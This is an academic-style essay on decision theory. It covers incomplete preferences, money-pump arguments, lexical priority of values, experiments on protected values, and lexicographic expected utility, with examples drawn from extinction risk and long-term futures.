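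*Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) builds a similar cone from comparisons between outcomes rather than lotteries, and treats the whole family of functions that fit these comparisons as the person's utility. With finitely many outcomes, the cone always includes its boundary, but lotteries still need a separate assumption. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) applies a finite-dimensional version of the multi-utility theorem in a quantum setting. It drops Completeness but has to assume that preferences are continuous over mixtures.

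Different lists of functions can represent the same preferences. Rescaling a function, adding a constant to it, or including an average of functions already on the list leaves every preference unchanged. Adding a third function with B at 0.25, or every function with B between 0.1 and 0.4, wouldn't change Vera's preferences. Her preferences fit any value for B in that range, so we can't conclude that she holds two rival opinions.

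*On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2008) develops a theory in which lotteries have utility intervals. B could then have the interval from 0.1 to 0.4 instead of a set of functions, which might seem simpler. But if one option beats another only when its whole interval lies higher, an obvious improvement may not count as better. For example, B with an extra good year might have the interval from 0.101 to 0.401, which overlaps with B's. A set of functions avoids this problem because the longer version scores higher on each function.

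### A single function that hides the gaps

Aumann's 1962 paper questioned Completeness but still used a single utility function. If a person prefers X to Y, X must have the higher expected utility, and if the person is indifferent, the two must have equal expected utility. But X can have the higher expected utility without the person preferring it.

Any value for B strictly between 0.1 and 0.4 gives Vera a function of this kind. If she uses 0.25 and maximises the function, she will never choose an option when she prefers another available one. But the function also ranks a 30% chance of A above B, although she has no such preference, and it gives B the same number as a 25% chance of A, as it would if she were indifferent. Nobody could tell from the function whether she has a gap, or where it begins and ends.

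The working version also proves that a function of Aumann's kind exists whenever the conditions of the multi-utility theorem hold. Gorno and Monteiro (2026), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, study when any one-way function exists, whether or not it takes the form of an expected utility. They assume neither Completeness nor Transitivity. Their first condition is that no loop of weak preferences contains a strict one. Their second, roughly, is that some countable family of groups of options separates every strictly ranked pair. They also prove that, if the preferences are transitive, each menu has a one-way function whose highest-scoring options are exactly the ones that nothing else on the menu beats. But different menus may need different functions, so the result does not provide a fixed scale of value.

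### Choosing between unranked options

A multi-utility representation describes Vera's preferences but doesn't determine whether she should take B or the 25% gamble. The most permissive rule lets her choose any option that no available alternative beats. A stricter rule, which the philosopher Caspar Hare calls prospectism, allows only options that rank highest under at least one utility function that fits her preferences. The two rules allow the same choices when there are two options, but can differ when there is a third. Let M be a lottery with a 12% chance of A, a 50% chance of B and a 38% chance of C.

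| Option | Expected utility with B at 0.1 | Expected utility with B at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| B for certain | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 25% chance of A, otherwise C | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| M | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Neither alternative beats M on both functions, so the permissive rule allows M. But M comes second on both, and it isn't best on any function with B between 0.1 and 0.4. Whether Vera may choose M depends on whether a compromise between her two valuations can be reasonable when it is best on neither.

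Other rules turn the set of utility functions into a complete ranking. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) treats the comparisons in a multi-utility representation as the ones a person is confident about, and studies ways to extend them to the remaining pairs. One is a cautious rule from 2015, designed mainly for money. For each utility function, the person finds the sure amount that is as good as the lottery, then values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts.

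The cautious rule is harder to apply to histories, because the result depends on how value is measured. If Vera measures value by the chance of A that would be just as good, the rule uses B's lowest value, 0.1, and she should accept an 11% chance of A with an 89% chance of extinction over B. If she measures value in good centuries like B, A is worth ten of them on one function and 2.5 on the other. The rule then uses A's lowest value, 2.5, and she should refuse any gamble with less than a 40% chance of A.

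Vera might instead weakly prefer one option to another whenever it scores at least as high on at least one function. She could then compare every pair, but she would violate Transitivity. She would weakly prefer a 15% chance of A to B (0.15 against 0.1 on the first function), and B to a 30% chance of A (0.4 against 0.3 on the second), yet prefer the 30% chance to the 15% chance. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) describes the same trade-off for people who have one utility function but several probability distributions. Requiring an option to do at least as well on every distribution keeps Transitivity but gives up Completeness, while requiring this on only one distribution keeps Completeness but gives up Transitivity.

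### A money pump against gaps

A series of choices can leave someone worse off even if each choice is permissible. Hanna cannot rank the Voyage against either the Garden or Garden+, which is the Garden with one more good year. Suppose she can decide which future comes about, and the current plan is Garden+. She may swap Garden+ for the Voyage, and then the Voyage for the Garden, since in each swap she doesn't prefer the future she gives up to the one she gets. She has now lost a good year she could have kept.

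Hanna could stop at any point without going against a preference, unlike Ana, whose circular preferences led her to pay for each change to her will. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) therefore considers the pump against Hanna unconvincing as it stands, but he uses it to build a stronger one.

Gustafsson starts from the principle that it is irrational to knowingly end up with a worse version of something you could have kept for free. If a series of choices is irrational, he argues, at least one choice in it must be irrational, unless the fault lies in the person's beliefs or preferences. Hanna's second swap seems rational, because Garden+ is no longer available by then and only the remaining options should matter, so the first swap must be irrational. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person actually does later, so the first swap was irrational even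 if Hanna would have stopped at the Voyage. He concludes that she should never give up an option for a later choice that includes a worse version of it and nothing she prefers to it.

This precaution protects Hanna from the first pump but exposes her to another. Suppose she starts with the Garden and knows that she will receive up to four offers, which end as soon as she accepts one:

1. the Garden, one year shorter
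2. the Garden, two years shorter
3. the Voyage
4. the Voyage, one year shorter

If she refuses all four, she keeps the full Garden. She reasons backwards from the last offer. She cannot rank the full Garden against the shorter Voyage, so she might accept the fourth offer. Under the precaution, she would therefore accept the third, because refusing it could leave her with the shorter Voyage. At the second offer, she would be choosing between the Garden minus two years and the Voyage. She cannot rank these either, so she might accept that offer too. Following the precaution again, she accepts the first offer, because by refusing she could lose two years instead of one. She gives up a year of the Garden that she could have kept by refusing every offer.

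Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences have no gaps, and he denies that this is too much to expect of people with limited minds. A person needs only a way of ranking two options when they come to compare them, just as a calculator can work out a sum without having stored the answer. That answers Aumann's worry about choices nobody will ever consider, but it doesn't help Hanna, who has compared her two futures carefully and still has no ranking.

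### Refusing anything worse than what you turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that Hanna can protect herself with a simple rule of never choosing an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. In the first pump, once she has given up Garden+, she keeps the Voyage and refuses the Garden. In the second, she can safely refuse the first offer. The rule then excludes the Garden minus two years, because she has turned down the Garden minus one year, and it excludes the shorter Voyage once she has turned down the full one. She can end up with the Voyage or the full Garden, and neither is worse than anything she gave up.

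If her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers, the rule never makes her act against a preference. Suppose the rule excluded one of two remaining options because it was worse than an option she had turned down, and she considered the other even worse. By transitivity, both would be worse than the option she had turned down. She would have foreseen this and kept that option.

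The rule conflicts with Gustafsson's assumption that only the remaining options should matter. He regards the option Hanna turned down as a sunk cost. Ignoring sunk costs is good advice when considering them would lead people to pass up something they prefer, such as leaving a dull play they paid to see. Hanna gives up nothing she prefers by remembering Garden+. It is hard to see why she must ignore information that prevents a loss, especially when the alternative is to form a preference she has no reason to hold.

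However, the rule can forbid every remaining option when events are unpredictable. Suppose Hanna gives up Garden+ for the Voyage, and a disaster then makes the Voyage impossible and leaves her with the Garden or extinction. Both are worse than Garden+, so the rule forbids both. She could fix the rule by comparing complete plans in advance, including what she would do after a disaster, and carrying out a plan that no other plan beats. This resembles McClennen's resolute choice. It requires less of Hanna than of Nora, who would have to turn down $2,400 that she preferred at the time.

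The rule also gradually makes a person act as though the gap were closing. If Vera turns down a 35% chance of A for B, she can't later exchange B for a gamble with less than a 35% chance of A. She still doesn't rank B against gambles with a 10% to 40% chance, but in practice only the range from 35% to 40% remains open. Someone with the same preferences who had first turned down B for a 15% chance of A would be bound differently. Over centuries, following the rule requires good records. Trustees who inherit the Voyage and can switch to the Garden need to know, and care, that their predecessors gave up Garden+.

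A person whose preferences have gaps can therefore avoid exploitation, but only by letting past choices restrict later ones. This matters for the other axioms too, because Gustafsson's argument for full Transitivity depends on first establishing Completeness.

### Taking the sweetener

Gaps can also make a single choice under uncertainty difficult. Hare's puzzle of opaque sweetening (2010) involves two lotteries over unranked prizes, one with a small bonus. Suppose a fair coin has already determined which of two levers brings about the Garden and which brings about the Voyage. Hanna doesn't know how the coin landed, but she knows that the left lever adds one good year to whichever future it produces.

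The left lever gives her an even chance of the longer Garden or the longer Voyage. The right lever gives her an even chance of the ordinary Garden or the ordinary Voyage. Independence implies that she should prefer the left lever, since it improves each prize without changing the probabilities. Every utility function in a set that represents her preferences also gives the left lever a higher expected utility.

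But if Hanna knew how the coin had landed, she would be comparing either the longer Garden with the Voyage or the longer Voyage with the Garden, and she would have no preference in either case. Miriam Schoenfield and others have defended the principle that if one option isn't better than another in any possible outcome, it isn't better overall. On their view, Hanna may pull either lever.

*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) points out that this principle conflicts with stochastic dominance. Under stochastic dominance, one lottery is better than another if, for every outcome, it offers at least as high a chance of something at least that good, and for some outcome a higher chance. Both expected utility theory and Buchak's risk-weighted theory satisfy it. A change to the example supports stochastic dominance. If a separate coin toss determined what the right lever does, both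 levers might produce the same kind of future, and the left lever would then be better. The objection to preferring the left lever would no longer apply, although each lever would offer the same chances as before.

In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Ryan Doody starts from Hare's puzzle and derives a further impossibility result. Several constraints each seem plausible for people who are ambivalent between options, but no decision theory can satisfy them all.

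### When no outcome is better

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) gives a harder case for sets of utility functions. Suppose someone wants more apples and more oranges, but has no settled exchange rate between them. She has no preference for or against gaining four apples and losing two oranges, or gaining four oranges and losing two apples. She can toss a coin to decide which trade to make.

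Let w be the value of an apple and 1 − w the value of an orange. A fair coin toss gives someone either four apples for two oranges, worth 4w − 2(1 − w), or four oranges for two apples, worth 4(1 − w) − 2w. The average value of the toss is 1 for every w. If her utility functions differ only in w, they all rank the toss above keeping what she has, so she must prefer the toss. But she will end up with one of the two trades, and she prefers neither to her present holdings.

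This violates what Lederman calls Negative Dominance, under which one lottery can be better than another only if at least one possible outcome of the first is better than at least one possible outcome of the second. The principle is weaker than Schoenfield's and allows Hanna to prefer the left lever, because the longer Garden is better than the Garden. Lederman proved that Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence when preferences have gaps of this kind, even if the person is averse to risk or cares less about each extra apple. The proof assumes, among other things, that gambles on a single good have a sure equivalent.

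Lederman also showed that a theory can keep Negative Dominance by giving up Independence for lotteries whose outcomes are unranked, but he could not find a simple utility formula for such a theory. Its violations of Independence seem unrelated to a concern for a guaranteed minimum, which is the usual explanation of the Allais choices, so they need a separate justification.

Tarsney and colleagues extend the problem to choices that affect several people. Suppose life as an artist and life as a banker are unranked, and that an extra $1,000 doesn't make the artist's life better than the banker's. The same coin decides the lives of two people:

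| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1, first person | artist | banker |
| Lottery 1, second person | banker | artist |
| Lottery 2, first person | artist with $1,000 more | banker |
| Lottery 2, second person | artist with $1,000 more | banker |

Each person has an even chance of either career in both lotteries, but Lottery 2 improves one of the careers. Lottery 2 therefore seems better for each person, and so better overall. But it produces either two artists or two bankers, while Lottery 1 always produces one of each. If the careers are unranked, the outcomes of the two lotteries seem unranked too, and Negative Dominance then implies that Lottery 2 isn't better.

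The authors present this as an argument against gaps, because removing the gap removes the conflict. If an artist's life is at least as good as a banker's, two better-paid artists are better than one of each. If a banker's life is better, two bankers are better than one of each. The two people could be two generations. The argument also works with groups in place of individuals and whole populations in place of careers, so it also threatens the imprecise comparisons Parfit used to resist his repugnant conclusion.

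Tarsney and colleagues set out a good reply for defenders of gaps. However we fill in the gap, some outcome of Lottery 2 is better than an outcome of Lottery 1, although which one depends on how we fill it. Defenders can replace Negative Dominance with a weaker principle that requires only this. The reply suits Broome's view that gaps come from vagueness, because it can be definite that some outcome is better but indefinite which one. It is less attractive to those who, like Schoenfield, insist that an option can't be better if it is not better in any particular case.

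An example from Tarsney and colleagues also casts doubt on whether Negative Dominance and the principle about what is better for each person can both hold without exception. It compares two lotteries with no limit on the possible population. In the first, everyone who exists has a two-thirds chance of a good life and a one-third chance of an equally bad one. In the second, the chances are reversed. Each person is equally likely to exist in both lotteries, so the first is better for everyone. But in every outcome of the first lottery, the last and largest group has bad lives and outnumbers all the other groups combined by one person. Total welfare is therefore certain to be negative in the first lottery and positive in the second. This conflict arises even if every pair of lives and populations can be ranked.

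### What a set of functions cannot fix

Multi-utility theory doesn't require a person to rank every pair of futures, but every function in the set still gives each outcome a real number, so objections to such numbers still apply. Suppose Walt has the preferences that earlier left B without a number. He prefers A to B, but he prefers a certain B to every gamble between A and C with any chance of C. Because he prefers B to these gambles even as the chance of A approaches certainty, the theorem's continuity condition requires him to weakly prefer B to A. He doesn't, so no set of utility functions can represent his preferences.

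A set of utility functions can represent someone with a milder attitude than Walt's. If two functions both put A at 1 and C at 0, but the first puts B at 1 and the second puts B at 0.4, the person prefers A to B and never prefers a gamble with any chance of C to a certain B. But this person doesn't prefer B to the 99% gamble, because the gamble scores higher on the second function, so they have a gap where Walt has a firm preference. Rankings like Walt's are difficult to represent even outside expected utility. Gorno and Monteiro show that if outcomes vary continuously in two respects, and the first always takes precedence over the second, not even a one-way function exists.

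The theorem of Dubra and colleagues does not cover a person for whom ever longer futures are better without limit, because it uses continuous functions on a compact set, which are always bounded. We could still give Vera two unbounded functions by letting utility grow in proportion to the number of flourishing years beyond A. A one-in-a-billion chance of a future 500 million times as long as A then has an expected utility of 0.5 on both functions, which is higher than either value for B. Vera must therefore give up a guaranteed good century for a gamble that will almost certainly end civilisation at once.

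## Do some values outrank any amount of others?

Many people would refuse Vera's gamble with civilisation however large the prize. They might say that survival has lexical priority over extra good years, meaning that no number of extra good years makes up for any loss of survival. The term comes from dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

Philosophers have made such claims about many kinds of value. Francis Hutcheson wrote in the eighteenth century that a short exercise of virtue has "incomparably greater value than the most lasting sensual pleasure". John Stuart Mill thought one pleasure was of higher quality than another if people who knew both well would not give it up for any quantity of the other. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, follow this idea forward to James Griffin, who argued in 1986 that fifty years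 at a very high level of well-being outrank any number of years barely worth living. The good years contain close relationships, beauty and accomplishment, while the poor ones contain only a slight surplus of simple pleasure over pain. Griffin thought the poor years would never add up to the fifty good ones, even if the simple pleasures never grew dull.

Absolute moral prohibitions have a similar structure. Someone who believes that killing an innocent person is always wrong will not do it, however large the benefit. Baron and Spranca (1997) suggest in *Protected Values* that such commitments express rules about actions rather than consequences. These rules can still affect how a person ranks histories, because a history includes who did what.

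Other people give priority to avoiding extreme suffering. On their view, no amount of mild pleasure, even a billion years of it, makes up for an hour of torture. Simon Knutsson distinguishes this priority of bads over goods from priority among goods and among bads, and notes that it can lead to an ethics focused on suffering.

### Any amount, or only enough

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz distinguish two kinds of superiority. One good is strongly superior to another if any amount of it, however small, is better than any amount of the other. It is weakly superior if some large enough amount of it is better than any amount of the other. Griffin called the strong relation "trumping" and the weak one "discontinuity", and his fifty-years example illustrates the weak one.

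Strong superiority is hard to believe of most goods. If music were strongly superior to warm baths, a single song would be worth more than a lifetime of baths. An essay on the blog Practical Ethics describes two readings of Mill. He may have meant that we would never give up an enjoyable evening with friends for any amount of a lower pleasure, even with many such evenings still to come, or only that we would never give up our capacity for such evenings. The second reading is much easier to accept, since people often skip an evening out to sleep. Saunders argues in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility* that Mill was not committed to lexical priority, and that quality and quantity of pleasure can be traded off as they can with wine.

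The distinction matters less for suffering when the future is long. Suppose no amount of any good makes up for even a minute of extreme suffering. Almost every long future will contain such a minute, so extinction would be better than nearly all of them. On the weak view, nothing can make up for extreme suffering once the total passes some larger amount. But in a civilisation that lasts millions of years, the total will eventually pass any fixed amount unless the civilisation abolishes extreme suffering first.

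### The long-lived oyster

BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster* reproduces a story from Roger Crisp's 1997 book on Mill, in which a soul in heaven has to choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster. Haydn writes wonderful music, enjoys success and dies at 77. The oyster feels only mild pleasure, like a person floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel in charge offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

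Over ordinary lifespans, giving one value lexical priority over another leads to the same choices as giving it a very large finite weight. Suppose Felix thinks that a year of Haydn's life is worth 10,000 oyster years, and Joan thinks that no number of oyster years is worth Haydn's life. If neither life can last more than 120 years, both will choose Haydn's. Haydn lived 77 years, so they will choose differently only if the oyster can live for more than 770,000 years, when Felix will prefer the oyster's life.

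The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart had already sided with Felix in *The Nature of Existence*. He compared a million years of a rich human life with an oyster-like existence, and concluded that the oyster's life would be better if it lasted long enough. Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, sets out four ways to resist him:

- The oyster has no idea of itself as something that lasts. It has a good today and another tomorrow, but these don't add up to a better life.
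- After some time, further pleasure stops being good for it.
- Further pleasure always adds something, but less and less, so the total never passes a certain limit.
- Human goods belong to a higher order, and enough of them is better than any amount of the oyster's pleasure.

In Parfit's version, a person chooses between a century of ecstasy and an endless life whose only good things are muzak and potatoes. The point about self-awareness doesn't help here, because the person living the endless life can remember past days and look forward to future ones.

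Kraut prefers the idea of higher orders and thinks our experience of the two kinds of good makes it self-evident. In his analogy, a student who writes many C papers is still worse than one who writes fewer A papers. But we know from experience only what a mild pleasure is like for an hour or a day, and the disputed claim is about thousands or billions of years. Most people would probably react the same way to an oyster life of a million years as to one of a billion. If our intuitions hardly change with a thousandfold increase, they are weak evidence that no increase could be enough.

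### Fifty small steps

The main argument against lexical priority connects the two lives through a series of small changes. Suppose lives came in 51 grades, with Haydn's at the top, the oyster's at the bottom, and each grade only slightly less rich than the one above. Twice as many years at the next grade down would plausibly make up for the slight loss. Haydn's 77 years are then no better than 154 years at the second grade, which are no better than 308 years at the third. After fifty steps, Transitivity implies that Haydn's life is no better than about 87 quadrillion years as an oyster.

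If every amount of one grade can be matched by some amount of the next one down, whatever the rate, then some amount of the lowest grade can match any amount of the highest. To reject this, Joan must say that at some step, enough of the higher grade is better than any amount of the grade just below it.

Suppose 77 years at the top grade are better than any number at the bottom. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that any complete and transitive ranking must then have a break between two adjacent grades, where some number of years at the higher grade is better than any number at the lower. If no number of years at the second grade is at least as good as the 77, the break is between the first two grades. Otherwise some number is, and by transitivity those years are also better than any number at the bottom. The same reasoning then applies to the second and third grades, and so on. If there is no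 break before the last two grades, it must lie between them.

### Breaking the chain

One reply is that the break can be much less dramatic than it sounds. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give an example with three goods, which we can think of as concerts, walks and baths. The first unit of each is worth 5, 3 and 2 respectively, and each further unit of the same good adds half as much as the one before.

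| | One | Two | Three | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerts | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| Walks | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Baths | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One concert is better than any number of baths, because the total value of the baths never reaches 4. Three walks are better than a concert, and three baths are better than one walk, but it doesn't follow that nine baths are better than a concert. After the first three baths, the next six add only about half a point, far less than the second and third walks add.

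Even if enough of each good in a ranking outweighs one unit of the next good up, enough of the lowest need not outweigh one unit of the highest. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* uses this result to defend the view that some bads are worse than any amount of others. Even if enough instances of a slightly milder pain are always worse than one instance of the next pain up, it doesn't follow that enough pinpricks are worse than torture.

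Weak superiority still appears between neighbours in the example, since two concerts are better than any number of walks. But the difference between 5 and 3 is modest, so weak superiority need not mean a vast difference in value. Cato, in a later article, also treats the distinction between weak and strong superiority as the key to these results.

This reply works only if a bath is worth less when there are many others. Suppose instead that replacing part of a life with something at least as good never makes the whole life worse. This resembles Independence, but it applies to goods that a person has together. If four baths are at least as good as one concert, then eight are at least as good as two, and 4,000 are at least as good as 1,000. Anyone who thinks that 1,000 concerts are better than any number of baths must then think that one concert is too, so weak superiority implies strong superiority.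 This is a problem for Griffin, who defended only the weak form and denied that it depends on simple pleasures losing value as their number grows.

Diminishing value has its own problems. The oyster's pleasure feels just as good in its millionth year as in its first, so it is unclear why the later pleasure should count for less. If the same rule applied to people instead of years, the value of a new life would depend on how many similar lives there were elsewhere.

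Another reply is to accept a sharp break and explain it. At Griffin's lowest level, people can no longer have satisfying relationships or appreciate great beauty, so the break might come where the last of these abilities disappears. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find a break easier to accept if well-being includes such achievements than if each step in the series only makes pleasures slightly less intense. However, the ability to love or understand can fade gradually, and it would be strange if so much depended on whether a trace of it remained.

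The break could also be vague. On Broome's account of vagueness, described earlier, it would be definite that one of the fifty steps fails, but no particular step would definitely be the one. This explains why each step looks acceptable on its own. But every precise version of "better" would still contain a sharp break, so vagueness explains why we can't find the break but doesn't remove it. Giving up Completeness doesn't remove it either. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that, if the ranking is transitive, there is still a step at which some amount of the higher grade is such that no amount of the lower grade is better than it. The two amounts might be unranked, as in Parfit's answer to his repugnant conclusion.

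The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have used arguments of this kind against Transitivity. If Transitivity is false, each longer, slightly duller life could be better than the one before, and Haydn's life could still be better than the oyster's. But these preferences form a cycle, as Ana's did over her bequests, so no utility function could represent them. It may be more reasonable to keep Transitivity and either agree with McTaggart or accept that there is a break in the sequence that we cannot locate.

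### From amounts to risks

Ranking one good above any amount of another does not by itself violate Continuity. Suppose a person's utility is the number of concerts they attend plus b/(b + 1), where b is the number of baths they take. Any number of baths adds less utility than one concert, so the person always prefers more concerts, and baths only break ties. This person still satisfies all four axioms if they maximise expected utility. The first bath adds 1/2 to their utility, so they would accept any risk below 50% of missing a concert to get it.

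Continuity fails if the priority also applies to risks. Suppose someone would refuse any chance of ending up with the oyster's life, however small, in exchange for one extra bath in Haydn's life. Then no single number can be the utility of Haydn's life without the bath, just as none could be the utility of B for Walt. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that a list of utilities in order of priority can describe such preferences.

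One can also argue against refusing such risks through a series of small steps. Temkin considered incomes that fall one dollar at a time from just over a million dollars a year to nothing. He argued that a person who accepts risks of small losses for chances of small gains must also accept some risk of a huge loss for a small gain. In *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005) found a flaw in his argument and gave a better proof, but added that it is harder to say what to conclude from the proof.

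The risk can be extremely small. Suppose a person thinks each income is exactly as good as a 51% chance of a dollar more and a 49% chance of a dollar less. Each dollar lost then matters about 4% more than the one before. This compounds, so with a million dollars, the person would risk losing everything for one extra dollar only if the chance of losing were below one in 10^17,000. They satisfy Continuity, but nobody could tell them apart from someone who refused every such risk.

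### Testing protected values

Psychologists use the term "protected values" for values that people say they would never trade away. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested in seven experiments whether people mean this literally. In the first, 50 students considered 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest. In 57% of their answers, they called the action unacceptable no matter how great the benefits were. When asked to imagine benefits that would justify the action, they could do so in about half of these cases, but they changed only about a tenth of their absolute answers.

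People were more flexible when their protected values conflicted. In two-thirds of cases where two programmes that a person considered protected competed for money, the person saw nothing immoral in cutting either one to save the other. At most one of two competing values can take priority over everything else, so these people cannot have meant literally that both do.

The test most relevant to Continuity concerned a new type of genetically engineered wheat. The wheat would bring a benefit, such as cheaper food or less child malnutrition, but might cause deaths from allergic reactions or drive a wild species to extinction. Participants had protected values in a given case if they said the wheat was acceptable only if it caused no harm, or was unacceptable even then. The table shows how often people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

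| Chance of the harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |

Many people who ruled out any harm therefore accepted a small risk of it, although in more than half of these cases they did not approve the wheat even at a risk of one in 10 million. Some may have treated such a tiny chance as zero. To check this, the last experiment also varied the number of harms, from one to 125. People with protected values were less willing to accept an action as the number rose. If a single extinction were already too bad for any benefit to justify, the number shouldn't have affected their willingness.

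Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". That description fits the wheat results better than those of the first experiment, where most absolute answers survived the challenge. Another paper called *Protected Values* (Tanner and Medin, 2004) found that changes in wording affected other people's choices but not those of people with strong protected values.

Whether people treat a value as absolute can still depend on how they are asked. In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin gave 74 students problems such as a dam that threatened 20 species of fish. Opening the dam would save them but make other species extinct. When asked for the most extinctions they would accept, students with protected values generally named lower numbers than the other students, but they accepted higher numbers than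 the others when answering yes or no to a series of specific numbers. Bartels and Medin suggest that asking for a limit draws attention to whether to act at all, while a series of numbers encourages people to weigh the consequences. If so, an absolute answer may reflect what a person was attending to more than how they would rank all the possible outcomes.

### A cent against a small chance of death

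The economist Kenneth Arrow gave a famous example of what Continuity implies. Most people prefer one cent to nothing, and nothing to death. If their preferences satisfy Continuity, they would accept some sufficiently small chance of death to gain a cent. Arrow admitted that this "may sound outrageous at first blush" (Chichilnisky, 2010, *The Foundations of Probability with Black Swans*). He also suggested replacing the cent with a billion dollars, which makes the implication sound much less outrageous.

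In a 1998 survey reported in *Valuing life* (2011), Chanel and Chichilnisky asked 64 members of a French economics research centre to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them deadly, and say whether they would swallow one at random for €152,450. Thirty-three refused. When the researchers asked 120 people in 2009, including 57 of the original group, 77 refused. If those who refused were maximising expected utility and valued small risks in proportion to their size, they valued their own lives at more than €152 trillion, over seven times the world's total output in 1998.

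The experiment used only one number of pills and one sum of money, so it doesn't show, as Chichilnisky concludes, that some people would refuse however many pills there were. Continuity requires only that people accept some chance of death, which could be one in a trillion. Some participants said they might have accepted for more money, so they did not give survival lexical priority over money. Others may have doubted the odds or disliked the idea of swallowing what might be poison. Of the 57 people who answered both times, 15 changed their minds, and nine of those had had children in between. Expected utility theory allows people to change their minds after having children, since dying when you have young children is a different outcome from dying without them.

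The usual reply to Arrow's example is that people take such risks every day, for instance by crossing a busy street to collect some money. Someone with a one-in-1,000 chance of dying this year faces the pill's risk of death about every 32 seconds. A person who gave survival lexical priority over money would cross the street for the money only if staying put were at least as dangerous.

This behaviour doesn't settle what people value because, as Baron and Leshner point out, people sometimes act against values they hold on reflection, and may regret it when they notice. Someone who crosses the street may simply not be thinking about the danger. A risk is harder to overlook when it becomes a policy. If all eight billion people alive took one pill each, about eight would probably die, so anyone who refuses to trade lives for money at any price should reject the scheme, even though each person's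 risk is tiny. But the same reasoning would rule out most roads. Of the five people who explained why they had changed their answers about the pill, one mentioned the bigger risks of everyday life, and that person had switched from refusing to accepting.

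## What does utility look like without Continuity, and can anyone act on it?

Someone who refuses to accept any risk of death for money, however small the risk, violates Continuity but may satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Independence. By Hausner's 1954 theorem, if a person's preferences satisfy those three axioms, each outcome gets an ordered list of numbers instead of a single number. To compare two lotteries, the person averages each entry separately, weighting by probability, and ranks the two resulting lists in dictionary order, so the higher first entry wins and later entries only break ties. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries in this way satisfies the three axioms. According to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025), von Neumann and Morgenstern had briefly considered the idea.

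Walt prefers a million flourishing years (A) to one more good century (B), but he prefers a certain B to every gamble with any chance of civilisation ending now (C). No single number fits B, but a list of two does. The first entry records whether civilisation survives the present danger, and the second how good its future is after that:

- A = (1, 1)
- B = (1, 0)
- C = (0, 0)

A gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise has the list (p, p). For every p below 1, its first entry is lower than B's, so Walt prefers B without comparing the second entries. When p is 1, the first entries are equal, and he prefers A because its second entry is higher. No value of p makes him indifferent between the gamble and B.

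### How many entries, and on what scale?

With n possible outcomes, a person never needs a list of more than n − 1 utility functions. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, sketch a proof that uses the same kind of cone as Vera's preferences. Walt welcomes every change that lowers the chance of C, and every change that keeps the chance of C the same and moves probability from B to A. The first utility function gives a positive value to changes that lower the chance of C, and zero to those that only move probability between A and B. The second separates welcome from unwelcome changes among those that scored zero. Each function uses up at least one dimension, and lotteries over n outcomes have only n − 1 dimensions because their probabilities add up to one. With infinitely many outcomes, the list may have to be endless unless a further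 axiom prevents it. Some theorists replace the list with a single number from a system that includes infinitely small quantities, as *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* explains.

An ordinary utility function is fixed except for its zero and unit. Lists allow a little more freedom, which Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, set out in full. A list u can become Lu + b, where b is any list of constants and L is a square table of numbers with positive entries on its diagonal and zeros above it. For two entries, this means

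new u_1 = a·u_1 + b_1,

new u_2 = c·u_2 + d·u_1 + b_2,

where a and c are positive and d can be any number.

For example, subtracting each first entry from the second gives A = (1, 0), B = (1, −1) and C = (0, 0) without changing Walt's preferences. C's second entry, which used to equal B's, is now higher. Second entries can therefore be compared only between lotteries with equal first entries, so asking whether extinction scores better or worse than B on quality is meaningless.

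We can't add part of the second entry to the first, because the result would describe someone willing to trade survival for quality. For example, if we add a tenth of it, A becomes (1.1, 1) while B stays at (1, 0), and any gamble with more than a 91% chance of A now beats B.

Giving a disaster a utility of minus infinity keeps utility a single number, but it makes every risk of that disaster equally bad, as Martin Smith explains in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. Suppose a doctor has three drugs that all cure a fatal disease but kill the patient with probabilities of 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. Any positive probability multiplied by minus infinity is minus infinity, so the drugs come out equally good, and no better than letting the patient die. If utilities are lists instead, the drugs' first entries are −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, and the doctor should choose the safest.

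Lists of utilities can describe some familiar kinds of caution. Blume and colleagues give an example from the economist John Chipman, in which an investor minimises the chance of bankruptcy and considers expected wealth only when two investments are equally safe. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* applies the same kind of utility to catastrophic environmental harm.

### When a trillionth decides

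Suppose Walt has to choose between two energy policies. The first has a 1% chance of causing immediate extinction and otherwise leads to B. The second has a chance of extinction that is higher by one in a trillion and otherwise leads to A. The second policy's first entry is lower by that amount, so Walt chooses the first policy. He gives up a 99% chance of 999,900 further good years. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone amounts to 0.008 expected deaths.

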